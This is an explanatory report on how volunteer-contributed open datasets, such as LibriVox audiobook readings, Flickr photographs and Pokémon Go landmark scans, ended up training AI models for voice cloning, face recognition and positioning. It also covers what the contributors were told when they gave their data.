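# Volunteers' Open Data and the AI Capabilities They Did Not Foresee

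## Volunteers, curators and model developers: who does what

AI developers train their models on large collections of text, images, sound and code, and some of the most widely used collections began as volunteer work. Volunteers have read books aloud, uploaded photographs, corrected encyclopaedia articles, written free software and logged sightings of birds and plants, and published the results where anyone could take them. Most had a human audience in mind. Models trained on this material can now do things few volunteers expected, some of them harmful. This raises the questions of what the volunteers agreed to and who is responsible for the consequences.

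LibriVox is a volunteer project that aims to turn every public-domain book into a free audiobook. According to LibriVox, someone suggests a book on the forum, a coordinator divides it up, and volunteers claim chapters. A reader needs a computer, free recording software and a microphone costing about 30 dollars, but no experience, and any accent is welcome. A second volunteer listens for stumbles and long pauses, the reader fixes them, and a third volunteer posts the finished chapter on the Internet Archive, a digital library, and in the LibriVox catalogue. Before the chapter is posted, the reader agrees to release the recording into the public domain, so that anyone can use it "however they wish", in the words of LibriVox's *Copyright and Public Domain*.

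In 2020 researchers at Facebook gathered more than 60,000 hours of these readings into *Libri-light*, a collection for training speech recognition, which turns speech into text. Kang, Yang and colleagues at the electronics company Xiaomi then matched about 50,000 of those hours to the printed text of the books and cut them into pieces of 2 to 30 seconds, also for speech recognition. The largest subset of their collection, *Libriheavy* (2023), holds recordings from 6,736 readers, with an average of seven and a half hours from each. Arata and Kurihara combined Libriheavy with other audio, about 170,000 hours in all, and trained a model to turn text into speech (*T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). Given some text and about three seconds of anybody's voice, the model speaks the text in that voice.

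This path is common. *VALL-E 2* (2024) and *FC-TTS* (2026) describe two more voice models trained on Libriheavy. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) treats audiobooks as the long-standing default open data for speech synthesis.

### The four roles

The LibriVox reader is a contributor, a person who gives data to a shared collection, usually unpaid and for a stated purpose. LibriVox is the hosting project, which accepts contributions, sets the terms for giving them and publishes them. Facebook and Xiaomi acted as curators. A curator collects, selects, documents and releases a dataset, whether or not it hosted the original contributions. Arata and Kurihara are downstream developers, as is anyone who trains a model on a dataset that others released.

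| Role | What it decides | What it can still change after release |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Whether to give, what to give and to which project | Future gifts, and almost nothing about past ones |
| Hosting project | The terms of giving, what volunteers read before they agree, quality checks | Terms for new contributions, and its own copies of old ones |
| Curator | Which items go in, how to cut and label them, the stated purpose, the licence, who may download | Corrections, warnings, new versions, withdrawal of its own copy |
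| Downstream developer | Which datasets to combine, what to train for, which safeguards to add, whether to publish the model | Nearly everything while the model stays on its own servers, little once others have downloaded it |

The right-hand column is shorter than one might expect because recordings are easy to copy. For example, OpenSLR distributes LibriSpeech, an older corpus of about 1,000 hours. Vassil Panayotov, who prepared it in 2014 with Daniel Povey's help, included the original audio files as he had downloaded them from the Internet Archive. The LibriSpeech documentation describes these files as a secure "snapshot". If a reader persuaded LibriVox to delete a chapter, the chapter would remain in the snapshot and in every copy of it.

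Curators who withdraw a dataset also cannot easily stop others from using it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked at seven withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of face photographs. Earlier researchers had found 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, while a new search in December 2022 found four. The drop may be partly due to the search method, and neither count could include companies that train models privately. Warnings about a dataset can also get lost, because people who build new datasets from old ones often leave out the original documentation, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

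The roles describe activities, and one organisation can take on several. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, hosts the Common Voice project, where people record short clips, and releases the resulting dataset, so it is both host and curator. Google was both curator and developer for *LibriTTS* (Zen, Dang and colleagues, 2019), building a corpus from LibriVox readings and training voice models on it to show that it worked. Two organisations can also share the hosting, as when LibriVox runs the catalogue and the Internet Archive stores the files. Before asking whether "the developer" or "the curator" ought to have done something, it therefore helps to check whether they were different people.

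### What training does with a recording

Training is a very long series of small corrections. In Arata and Kurihara's system, a program first turns each recording into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of 65,536 short sounds, fifty of them for every second of audio. The model receives the written sentence and the tokens so far, and it assigns a probability to every sound that could come next. The program then looks up the token that actually came next and nudges the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that this token would have been a little more probable. The quantity that training tries to make small is

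L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, text)

where yₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the total, and if it gave it 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. So confident mistakes cost the most. Arata and Kurihara ran about 143,000 rounds of correction, each on roughly 240,000 tokens, over two weeks.

The formula has no term for imitating a voice, but predicting the next fiftieth of a second of a stranger's reading is much easier if the model picks up the stranger's pitch, accent and pace from the seconds before. A model trained on thousands of readers has to do this, because it can't rely on a single voice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give roughly this explanation of VALL-E, Microsoft's first model of this kind, in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They trained it on Libri-light, which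 gave them at least a hundred times as much audio as earlier voice systems typically had. They did not train it separately to copy voices; any opening stretch of a training clip served as the prompt for the rest. When the model is used, three seconds of a new person's speech take the place of that opening.

In one of their experiments, they withheld the speech sample from the first of the model's two stages. Its score for resemblance to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while its rate of wrong words stayed at 5.9 per cent. This shows that the model takes the voice from the sample, having learned from the training recordings how to continue whatever voice it is given. The person such a model imitates is therefore usually someone who never read for LibriVox. An ethical account that considered only the contributors' interests would miss most of the people whom misuse can hurt.

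Text models are built in a similar way. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. Developers first train a model on as large and varied a collection as they can, so that it learns "general" properties of a language, and then tune it for particular tasks. A capability, meaning something a trained model can do, results from the whole collection, the training objective and the later tuning together. The purpose for which someone made one item in the collection does not limit what the model can do. Any one item also contributes little. The average Libriheavy reader's seven and a half hours make up less than one twenty-thousandth of what Arata and Kurihara used.

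Curators also change the purpose of data before any training starts, through ordinary and fairly sensible decisions. Panayotov made LibriSpeech for speech recognition. Other researchers began to use it for speech synthesis because, as Zen and colleagues explain, it was large and had many speakers and few restrictions. But it was not very good for synthesis because the sound quality was too low, the audio was split at pauses in mid-sentence, and the punctuation was gone. So Zen and colleagues went back to the original LibriVox files and made a version without those faults, with 585 hours of speech from 2,456 readers. Recordings made for listeners thus became training data for speech recognition and then for speech synthesis, and this required no deception.

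### Openness, dual use and licences

An open dataset is a collection that anyone may download and reuse, under a public licence or under none. Open Knowledge's stricter Open Definition requires that anyone be free to use, modify and share the data for any purpose, subject at most to conditions that preserve its provenance and openness. The permission must be irrevocable, and the licence may not exclude a field of endeavour such as business. Emilia, the online audio collection that Arata and Kurihara combined with Libriheavy, does not meet this definition because its licence covers only non-commercial academic research. The Open Data Handbook adds that people must be able to get the data in bulk, in machine-readable form, for no more than the cost of copying. These technical requirements matter about as much for AI as the legal ones, because collecting training data one chapter at a time is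 impractical.

Something is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The harm must be serious, or the term would cover kitchen knives and most other objects. Voice cloning clearly qualifies. Arata and Kurihara suggest audiobooks as a use for their model and, under the heading of dual-use risks, list impersonation, fraud and the synthesis of a person's voice without consent. The label fits the model better than it fits the volunteers' recordings. A recording of one chapter of a Victorian novel is hardly dual-use, but it is harder to say whether the term applies to 50,000 hours of such recordings sorted by speaker.

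A licence sets the terms on which strangers may reuse a work. The most permissive option is a public domain dedication, in which an author gives up copyright and all control based on it. Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes public licences, provides a standard text for this called CC0. The *CC0 FAQ* calls it "a one-way street". The author cannot take the work back, demand credit or object to a use, however distasteful. Anyone who applies CC0 to a work also gives up their own publicity and privacy rights in it, but other people who appear in the work keep theirs.

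Under an attribution licence, the author keeps the copyright and lets anyone reuse the work, commercially or otherwise, if they give credit. A share-alike condition also requires people who adapt the work to release the result on the same terms. Copyleft is the general name for this condition, which is most familiar from software, where the GNU General Public License imposes it on modified programs. How any of these conditions apply to a trained model is disputed.

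The licence terms can also change when curators turn recordings into datasets. LibriVox readers attach no conditions to their recordings. Panayotov (2014) put an attribution licence on LibriSpeech, and *FC-TTS* lists Libriheavy under the Apache licence, which was written for software. The curators' terms presumably cover only what the curators added, since the original recordings are still in the public domain and anyone can use them.

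### Three ways that data reaches a model

Some people knowingly contribute data to train AI. Common Voice asks visitors to read sentences aloud and check one another's clips, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* page tells them that a few moments of their time will "make AI work better for everyone". These contributors may not know, however, what systems trained on their recordings will be able to do.

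Other data comes from people who did not volunteer it. Developers and curators copy text, pictures and sound from the web, and the people who made them may never find out. Participants in the research project behind the paper by Jernite and colleagues worried about the indiscriminate use of crawled web text and the rights of its authors. A web crawl can also pick up openly licensed work, and Emilia's curators filtered for such material. But publishing a podcast under an open licence is quite different from contributing it to a shared collection.

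LibriVox readers fall between these two groups. They knowingly gave their recordings away on very broad terms, but for a purpose other than training AI. The same is true of people who wrote encyclopaedia articles for readers or identified beetles for naturalists. Their case is the difficult one because they did consent, and the dispute is over how much that consent covers. A single model can use more than one kind of source, as Arata and Kurihara's does, so the distinction works better for classifying data and contributors than for classifying models.

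How much did donated data add to what models can do, and would developers have reached the same capabilities without it? What did the hosting projects tell people before they gave? Can consent cover a use that nobody had imagined when it was given, and if a stranger misuses the model, is the contributor partly to blame? What have communities done since learning how their data was used, and how much can a licence prevent? Curators saw the whole collection, while each volunteer saw only a small part of it. What could the curators have foreseen, and should they have a duty to try?

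## What the contributed data made possible

The claim that LibriVox recordings "enabled" voice cloning might mean that nobody could have built the models without them. It might also mean only that the models work better because of them, or that developers picked them because they were free, when other recordings would have done just as well. A volunteer who wonders what they helped bring about would want to know which of these is true.

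Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection D, and let S be a part of D, such as one reader's chapters or everything from LibriVox. Let C(D) be how well the model does at a task, and let τ be the level at which it counts as having the capability. For voice cloning, τ might be the point at which a relative would believe that a cloned voice on the phone was real.

- S was necessary if C drops below τ without S, and no other data that the developer could have obtained at the time would have brought it back up.
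- S improved the capability if C(D) is higher than C(D without S).
- S was replaceable if some other obtainable data R would have made up the loss, so that C(D without S, plus R) is about equal to C(D).

Data can improve a capability and still be replaceable, which seems to be the most common situation. Whether it is replaceable depends partly on how much of the data is considered. Recorded speech as a whole was obviously necessary, though no single reader's recordings were. It also depends on the developer, since a company with a billion users can get data that a university can't.

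The standard way to measure a data source's contribution is an ablation, which means training a model without that source and comparing it with the model trained on all the data. The difference, C(D) − C(D without S), doesn't show whether other data could have replaced S. Ablations can also mislead when two sources overlap. If half of a model's audio comes from audiobooks and half from podcasts, and either half would be enough, then removing either one alone shows almost no loss, even though the model needs at least one of them. Developers seldom run ablations on their largest models because they would have to pay for the training twice, so much of the evidence is indirect.

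### Cloned voices

Some early speech models trained on LibriSpeech copied its readers' voices. Deep Voice 3 could speak in more than 2,400 of them, but it had to learn each one during training. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Google that can copy a voice it wasn't trained on from about five seconds of speech. One network turns the sample into 256 numbers that describe the voice, a second uses those numbers and a text to predict which frequencies should sound when, and a third turns the frequencies into audio.

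Jia and colleagues trained their two speech-generating networks once on 436 hours of LibriSpeech, from 1,172 volunteer readers, and once on VCTK, a research corpus of 44 hours from 109 speakers. Listeners rated the resulting speech from 1 to 5. For voices not used in training, the LibriSpeech version scored 4.12 for naturalness and 3.03 for resemblance to the real speaker, while the VCTK version scored 4.20 and 3.28. Each version had its own test speakers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the volunteers' recordings gave no visible advantage despite providing about ten times as many hours. Jia and colleagues attributed this mainly to LibriSpeech's background noise and missing punctuation.

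To train the network that describes voices, Google used 36 million voice searches by 18,000 people in the United States, which it already had, rather than either corpus. Jia and colleagues found that copying an unfamiliar voice requires training on thousands of speakers, and Google had that many without LibriVox. So Google could have replaced LibriSpeech in 2018, but a university group without voice searches of its own could not have done so as easily.

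Wang and colleagues then greatly increased the scale, training VALL-E on the 7,439 readers of *Libri-light*. In a LibriSpeech test, listeners rated the model's resemblance to unfamiliar speakers 0.93 points higher than that of the best earlier system. On VCTK, listeners found its speech about as natural as real recordings. Wang and colleagues credit much of this to the amount and variety of the data. They may well be right, but they also changed the method by treating speech as a sequence of tokens to predict, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

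An experiment at the video-call company Zoom suggests that training method matters a lot. Janiczek, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Adversarial Training for Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, trained two cloning models on the same data, Libriheavy plus 500 hours of cleaned-up LibriVox audio. One was trained with an additional network that learned to distinguish its output from real speech. On an automatic measure of resemblance, the model trained without this network scored 0.48 and the other 0.55, while two genuine recordings of the same person scored 0.57. The better training method therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap without new data. The resulting model is small enough to run in real time on an ordinary processor. The team also improved the model by discarding almost 7 per cent of Libriheavy, every passage containing numerals, because errors in the transcripts taught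 the model to skip digits.

Kang and colleagues came closest to an ablation of LibriVox recordings. They trained the same kind of speech recogniser on three nested subsets of Libriheavy and tested each resulting model on LibriSpeech.

| Hours of training audio | Readers | Wrong words, clearer recordings | Wrong words, harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 417 | 4.05% | 9.89% |
| 5,042 | 1,531 | 2.35% | 4.82% |
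| 50,794 | 6,736 | 1.62% | 3.36% |

Without nine tenths of the recordings, the error rate on clear speech would rise from 1.62 to 2.35 per cent. Users might notice the difference, but the recogniser would still be useful. So most of the recordings improved the capability without being necessary for it. The returns from more data can also diminish quickly. In one baseline experiment in *Libri-light*, increasing the untranscribed audio from 600 to 6,000 hours cut the word error rate from 49.3 to 44.7 per cent, and another tenfold increase cut it only to 43.9 per cent.

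These figures are only a rough guide to cloning. A cloning model has to reproduce the differences between voices that a recogniser has to ignore, so variety of speakers probably matters more for cloning. The smaller portions of Libriheavy have fewer readers as well as fewer hours, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the difference in results.

The LibriSpeech readers also contributed in a way that an ablation would miss. Kang and colleagues first transcribed Libriheavy's audio with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech so that they could match it to the printed books. Removing the LibriSpeech readers from a cloning model's training data would therefore not remove their influence on how everyone else's recordings were cut and labelled.

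### One reader's share

Libriheavy contains 50,794 hours of audio from 6,736 readers, an average of 7.54 hours each, or 0.0148 per cent of the total. The amount per reader varies greatly. When Kang and colleagues chose readers with little audio for their test sets, they ended up with about ten minutes per person.

A share of the data is not the same as a share of the result. One can get a rough idea of the latter from the table above. Between the middle row and the bottom row, a tenfold increase in audio lowered the error rate by 0.73 percentage points. If the trend is smooth, then taking away one average reader raises the error rate by

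0.73 × log₁₀(50,794 / (50,794 − 7.54)) ≈ 0.00005 percentage points,

or about one extra wrong word in every two million. No test in use could detect this. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that all readers are interchangeable, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands before one reader's absence became noticeable.

The individual effects also don't add up to the joint effect. Multiplying one reader's tiny effect by 6,736 readers gives about 0.3 percentage points, yet a recogniser trained on no recordings would not recognise anything. The individual effect is only the difference one reader makes when all the others have contributed. Whether a person's responsibility depends on the individual effect or the joint one is a moral question.

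### Where else the speech could have come from

In 2023 Wang and colleagues wrote that speech synthesis systems needed clean studio audio and got worse when trained on speech crawled from the internet. If that had remained true, audiobooks would have been hard to replace as training data, because few other sources offer thousands of hours of careful reading by thousands of people.

Arata and Kurihara's 2026 model was trained on about 100,000 hours of English speech, 50,000 of Mandarin and 20,000 of Japanese. Libriheavy has about 50,000 hours, all in English, so it can account for at most half of the English audio and 30 per cent of the total. The Mandarin and Japanese came from Emilia, whose curators collected speech from podcasts and video sites. On an automatic measure of voice similarity, where 1 means identical, the model's clones scored 0.722 in Mandarin and 0.677 in Japanese. They scored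 0.747 in Korean, which was not in the training data.

Arata and Kurihara did not train a version without Libriheavy, but another model in their comparison comes close to that experiment. F5-TTS's developers trained its main model on about 95,000 hours of English and Mandarin from Emilia, with no LibriVox audio. It scored 0.864 for resemblance in Mandarin, the highest in the comparison, though it also garbled many words. So it is possible to clone voices with almost no contribution from the LibriVox readers. The exception is the ready-made program that turns F5-TTS's output into sound, which was trained on LibriTTS, the corpus that Google built from LibriVox readings.

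YouTube is the other obvious source. GigaSpeech, a 10,000-hour collection from 2021, combines YouTube videos with podcasts and audiobooks. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025) reports that a YouTube creator sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that the company had transcribed millions of hours of video to train its models. The lawsuit concerns text models, but a developer who has the videos also has the recorded voices. Without LibriVox, developers would probably have relied more on recordings that people had never agreed to give away.

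Sharma and colleagues make the stronger claim that contributions to early datasets such as LibriSpeech have exposed voice actors to cloning, fraud and reputational damage. Their evidence is interviews with 20 professional voice actors. The interviews are informative about how cloning affects these actors, but they don't link any of the harm to LibriSpeech or to a model trained on it, which would be difficult given the substitutes.

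The recordings plausibly mattered mainly for who could build these models and how soon. In 2018, Google had its own voice-search recordings. Free corpora gave comparable material to everyone else, including Zoom and two authors in Tokyo who published their model's weights for anyone to download.

### Faces from Flickr

Face recognition followed a similar path, but the people who contributed the pictures were mostly not the people in them. The photo-sharing site Flickr opened in 2004 and encouraged users to choose Creative Commons licences, and by 2010 it held over 100 million pictures under them. In 2014 researchers from Yahoo Labs, Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the CIA, published YFCC100M, a collection of 99.2 million of these photographs and 800,000 videos. They meant it as legally usable material for all kinds of research.

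In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington built the MegaFace dataset from faces they found in YFCC100M. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey later examined its records, and his *MegaFace* (2021) reports 3,311,471 photographs from 48,383 Flickr users, with about 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people. The average contributor supplied 68 photographs, or 0.002 per cent of the total, and there are about 14 photographed people for every photographer. Unlike LibriVox readers, who gave away recordings of their own voices, Flickr users usually gave away the faces of relatives, friends and wedding guests.

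By 2016 more than 300 research groups were working with MegaFace. Harvey lists Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Samsung, SenseTime and Tencent among the companies that used it. The *New York Times* found that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii had downloaded it. Requests for it had come from Europol, the Danish and Turkish police, and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces. Other curators made new datasets from it, including one for estimating age and one for recognising people in low-resolution images, such as security camera images.

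A download request is weaker evidence than a published experiment, and neither proves that a particular product depends on the data. Some companies trained models on MegaFace, but it became famous as a test. Vendors ran their systems on it, compared scores and advertised the results. Developers use test results to decide which methods to keep, and buyers such as police forces use them to choose products, so the photographs may have advanced face recognition even where no one trained a model on them.

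IBM drew on YFCC100M again in 2019 for Diversity in Faces, a set of about one million images. According to Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021), IBM wanted to correct the bias of earlier datasets, which consisted overwhelmingly of light-skinned people and men. A system that confuses dark-skinned women with one another can get the wrong person arrested, but data that makes it more accurate also makes it better at following them around a city. After a news report made the dataset widely known, a photographer sued IBM.

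Harvey's *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data* (2021) covers 30 public datasets with over 24 million face images, most of which came from sources other than Flickr. Search engines supplied more than 15 million, Flickr over 5.8 million (roughly a quarter), the film database IMDb over 2.5 million and security cameras nearly 500,000. None of the people pictured had explicitly agreed to this use. Researchers with connections to China's National University of Defense Technology worked with images from this pool, which included thousands of photographs that American embassies had posted on Flickr.

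The large companies didn't need the public photos. Facebook presented DeepFace in 2014, trained on about four million photographs from a social network. Google followed in 2015 with FaceNet, using between 100 million and 200 million face images from a private collection. Both systems came before MegaFace and matched or approached human accuracy on the standard test of the time. The Washington group described its later work on the dataset as creating a "level playing field", which seems a fair description of what the Flickr users made possible. Without them, accurate face recognition would still have existed, but fewer groups would have had it for some time.

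### Code and encyclopaedia articles

With code, the contributed data as a whole comes much closer to being necessary. In 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. On 164 small programming problems, Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt. GPT-3, the general model OpenAI started from, solved none. GPT-J, a smaller model whose mostly textual training data included some GitHub code, solved 11.4 per cent. The comparison is almost an ablation, and the effect is far larger than in any of the speech experiments.

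It is also hard to think of a substitute for public code. Large software companies have private code, but far less than is publicly available, and nobody else can train on it. However, paid employees as well as volunteers contribute to GitHub, and no experiment has separated their contributions. Newer training methods depend less on human examples. Because a computer can run a program and check whether it works, a developer can let a model attempt millions of tasks and reinforce the attempts that pass.

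The coding models of 2026 can find exploitable flaws in software, and programmers use the same models to secure open-source libraries. Public repositories plausibly helped with both, since they contain old mistakes alongside their fixes. How much they helped is unclear, because the leading companies don't publish which repositories they train on. Open-source maintainers are in an unusual position because attackers can use this capability against the code that contributed to it.

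Wikipedia's share of training data was once very large. When Google trained BERT, an influential language model, in 2018, English Wikipedia supplied 2.5 billion of the 3.3 billion words, and books supplied the rest. In 2020 Wikipedia made up only 3 per cent of the text used to train GPT-3, even though OpenAI used its articles more often than ordinary web pages. The figure for Meta's first LLaMA model, in 2023, was 4.5 per cent. The share fell mainly because developers added so much text from the rest of the web, while Wikipedia grew slowly by comparison.

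These percentages understate what the editors contributed. Meta selected web pages for LLaMA with a filter trained to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia articles cite as a reference, and discarded the rest. Volunteers' years of arguments about reliable sources thus shaped the selection of text that no Wikipedia editor had written. Many chatbots also now search the web before they answer, and often read Wikipedia articles. Removing the articles from the training data would change neither the filter nor the search results. Developers could replace much of the factual content with other websites, some of which copied it from Wikipedia.

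### Sightings and sequences

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs of plants and animals and help one another to name them. Its curators and outside researchers released a training set in 2017 with 859,000 images of over 5,000 species, and models trained on such images now suggest a name as soon as a user takes a picture. Another kind of model learns from the places. In 2023 researchers used 35.5 million iNaturalist observations to train a model that estimates where each of about 47,000 species lives, including areas from which nobody has reported it.

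Poachers might use the contributed data, or models trained on it, to find rare species. The risk from published locations is documented. After zoologists described a gecko from southern China, *Goniurosaurus luii*, and published where they had found it, collectors for the pet trade wiped it out at that site, as Stuart and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2006. The collectors needed only the published description. It is reasonable to conjecture that a poacher might also use a trained model to find a population that no one has recorded, but range models are usually too coarse to lead anyone to a particular cliff, and iNaturalist blurs the coordinates of threatened species by default.

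The effect of one observation on a model depends on how often the species has been recorded. One photograph of a robin makes almost no difference, but if only three people have photographed a rare orchid, each supplied a third of what any model can learn about it. A contributor with a tiny share of the dataset can therefore have a large influence on outputs about rare species, which are the ones poachers want.

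Biology also provides the clearest evidence of what models lose when data is withheld. Scientists deposit the genetic and protein sequences they determine in public databases partly because journals and funders require it, so they are contributors in a looser sense than LibriVox readers. The developers of ESM3, a model trained on proteins, and Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, withheld some viral data as a precaution. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary of an article by Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues in *Science*, reports that ESM3 did substantially worse on virus-related tasks without viral proteins. It reports a similar decline in Evo 2 without the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

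Here, an identifiable part of the data contributes strongly to a specific part of the capability, and the rest of the collection doesn't make up for its absence. Substitutes are also scarce. Developers who lose access to audiobooks can turn to podcasts, but natural sequences can be obtained only by sampling and reading them. Bloomfield and colleagues use these results to argue for limits on access to a narrow range of new pathogen data. However, the experiments concern whole categories of data, so they do not indicate that any one laboratory's deposit was important.

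### The Pokémon Go scans

Players of Pokémon Go, by contrast, contributed to a dataset that was never open. In this 2016 mobile game, players walk to real landmarks to catch imaginary creatures. From 2021 its maker, Niantic, offered in-game rewards to players who filmed a landmark from all sides and uploaded the video. Players had to opt in and choose to make these scans. Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024) state in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*, written for Niantic, that merely walking around while playing doesn't train an AI model.

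Niantic used the scans to build a positioning system that locates a camera to within centimetres by comparing its image with a three-dimensional map. By November 2024 it had trained more than 50 million small networks for individual places and was planning a single large model that would generalise across them. The small networks worked only for views similar to those they were trained on. If players had filmed just the front of a church, the system could not locate a camera behind it, whereas a large model could infer roughly what the back looked like from thousands of other churches. In 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, and the mapping business became a separate firm, Niantic Spatial, which kept the scans.

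On 16 December 2025 Niantic Spatial and Vantor, a company that sells satellite imagery and mapping software to defence and intelligence agencies, announced a partnership to let drones, vehicles and people on the ground share coordinates when an enemy jams or fakes GPS signals. According to Vantor (2025), Niantic Spatial's model locates users on the ground, while aircraft find their position with Vantor's software and terrain data. Headlines about game data steering drones omit this distinction. Under the announced design, the players' scans would contribute to positioning on the ground and would affect drones mainly through the shared coordinates.

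The Dutch newspaper *Trouw* drew wide attention to the arrangement in June 2026. *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players* (NL Times, 2026) reports that Vantor told *Trouw* it would not use Pokémon Go data directly, but declined to confirm whether the scans had helped train the model it planned to deploy. Niantic Spatial had said earlier, about a different customer, that the scans trained an "early version" of its model. It said it had nothing new to share about the defence partnership.

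Niantic Spatial soon told Kotaku that handing over the scans is not part of the agreement, that the scans were "one component" in training its models, and that a model is neither a copy of the scans nor a way to access them. *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026) reports that both companies told the *Guardian* that Vantor had not received the scans and that Niantic had used them to train its foundation models. These statements are compatible, since a company can license a model and keep the data. Kotaku also reports that Vantor denied that the data was used to create the model. This denial goes further than the answer *Trouw* received and conflicts with what both companies told the *Guardian*.

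Neither firm has said whether the version that Vantor deploys descends from the one trained on the scans, though it probably does, given how companies usually develop models. Vantor also won a separate US Army contract in February 2026, worth up to 217 million dollars, for three-dimensional terrain used in training and mission rehearsal. According to The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones*, there is no public evidence that the scans will play any part in the contract.

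Reports also disagree about the size of the dataset. NL Times and DroneXL, a news site about drones, both following *Trouw*, refer to about 30 billion scans. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) gives 30 billion images and hundreds of millions of scans. Based on Niantic's own figures, the 30 billion almost certainly refers to images. In late 2024 the company received about a million scans a week, each with hundreds of images. At that rate, collecting 30 billion scans would have taken more than 570 years. Scanning lasted roughly 200 weeks, which gives about 200 million scans, or an average of 150 images per scan if there were 30 billion images.

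Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, told *Trouw* that without the players' scans the system's development "would never have progressed so quickly". This claim about speed is more careful than saying that the scans were necessary. Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, Brian McClendon, told Gioino that the company treats player data as high-quality examples from which a model learns to interpret poorer images. A spokesperson added that "no single source defines the model". Customers' robots now supply a growing part of the training data.

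The company has described the same scans differently at different times. In 2024, when it wanted to show what set it apart, Brachmann and Prisacariu called the data unique because people had filmed on foot in places cars can't reach, and said few organisations had access to anything like it. In 2026, when journalists asked about drones, the company described the scans as one component among several. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the model had changed in between, but each suited the company at the time.

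Outsiders can usually find out how an open dataset was used by reading published papers. Zoom's researchers and two researchers in Tokyo named Libriheavy in their papers and gave the number of hours. Pokémon Go players have to rely on what spokespeople choose to confirm. Niantic, however, could decide who received the players' scans, and new scans stopped coming in when it sold the game. LibriVox cannot control who receives its recordings.

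## What contributors were told

LibriVox has warned its volunteer readers since at least 2007 that other people can do whatever they like with the recordings, but not that somebody might use them to build a synthetic voice. People can cite the warning as evidence that the volunteers agreed to everything, or cite the omission as evidence that LibriVox deceived them.

Disclosure here means what a project tells contributors before they give, in a place where they are likely to read it. A remark deep in a forum thread barely counts. A notice can disclose four different things:

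- the purpose, or what the project itself wants the contribution for
- the legal permission, or what other people may do with it
- the limits of control, or what the project cannot prevent or undo afterwards
- the uses to expect, or what people have done with such material and are likely to do next

A notice can inform contributors well in one respect and badly in another. A CC0 label, for example, grants a very broad legal permission but doesn't explain what that permission allows. A statement of purpose can mislead contributors if they take it for a limit on what others may do. Whether a good notice also produces valid consent is a separate question.

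### LibriVox

LibriVox's *August 2007 Template* (2007), a worksheet for translators, preserves the website's wording from that month. LibriVox told readers that all their recordings would go into the public domain, and other people could sell them, broadcast them, put them in commercials, play them at political rallies, chop them up and remix them. It also gave four stranger examples: someone might sell a recording to raise money for a charity the reader dislikes, sample a book of fables in a violent rap song, play Darwin in the background of a pornographic film, or use a volunteer's summary of *Frankenstein* to promote a Hollywood film. LibriVox called these uses far-fetched but acceptable, and added, "You really have to let go!"

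LibriVox's current page keeps the four examples and the warning but no longer mentions commercials or political rallies. LibriVox now lists ways people have used the recordings, such as in YouTube videos, art installations and CDs to sell on eBay. It also admits that it would prefer people not to use them in some ways. On a separate page about eBay, LibriVox explains that it gives up all rights to the files and so can't make anyone credit the project.

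This statement is unusually frank about permission and control, but its examples are less helpful than they seem. In all of them, someone uses a volunteer's recording or summary in a setting the volunteer didn't choose. Any words heard in a volunteer's voice are still words the volunteer read aloud. A volunteer who considered these examples could reasonably conclude that the worst outcome was having their work appear alongside something embarrassing.

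Voice cloning doesn't fit that pattern, because a synthetic copy of a reader's voice can say things the reader never read. A model trained on thousands of readers can also imitate strangers without anyone playing the recordings again. "Chop them up", from 2007, comes closest, and curators did later chop the recordings into pieces of a few seconds, but few readers would have guessed why.

LibriVox's founder, Hugh McGuire, explained the policy more fully in *why public domain and not creative commons?* He probably wrote it in the first half of 2008, since Creative Commons' *LibriVox* (2008) describes it as recent on 2 June. He wrote that LibriVox gives its recordings away "no strings attached", and that he wouldn't mind if Nike used a reading of *Walden* to sell shoes. He hoped people would find more useful things to do with the recordings than sell them on CD, and expected commercial users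 to make something new. People who disliked these terms could publish their readings elsewhere. This comes close to saying that unforeseen uses were part of the purpose, but McGuire wrote it on his own blog, where a new volunteer might never see it.

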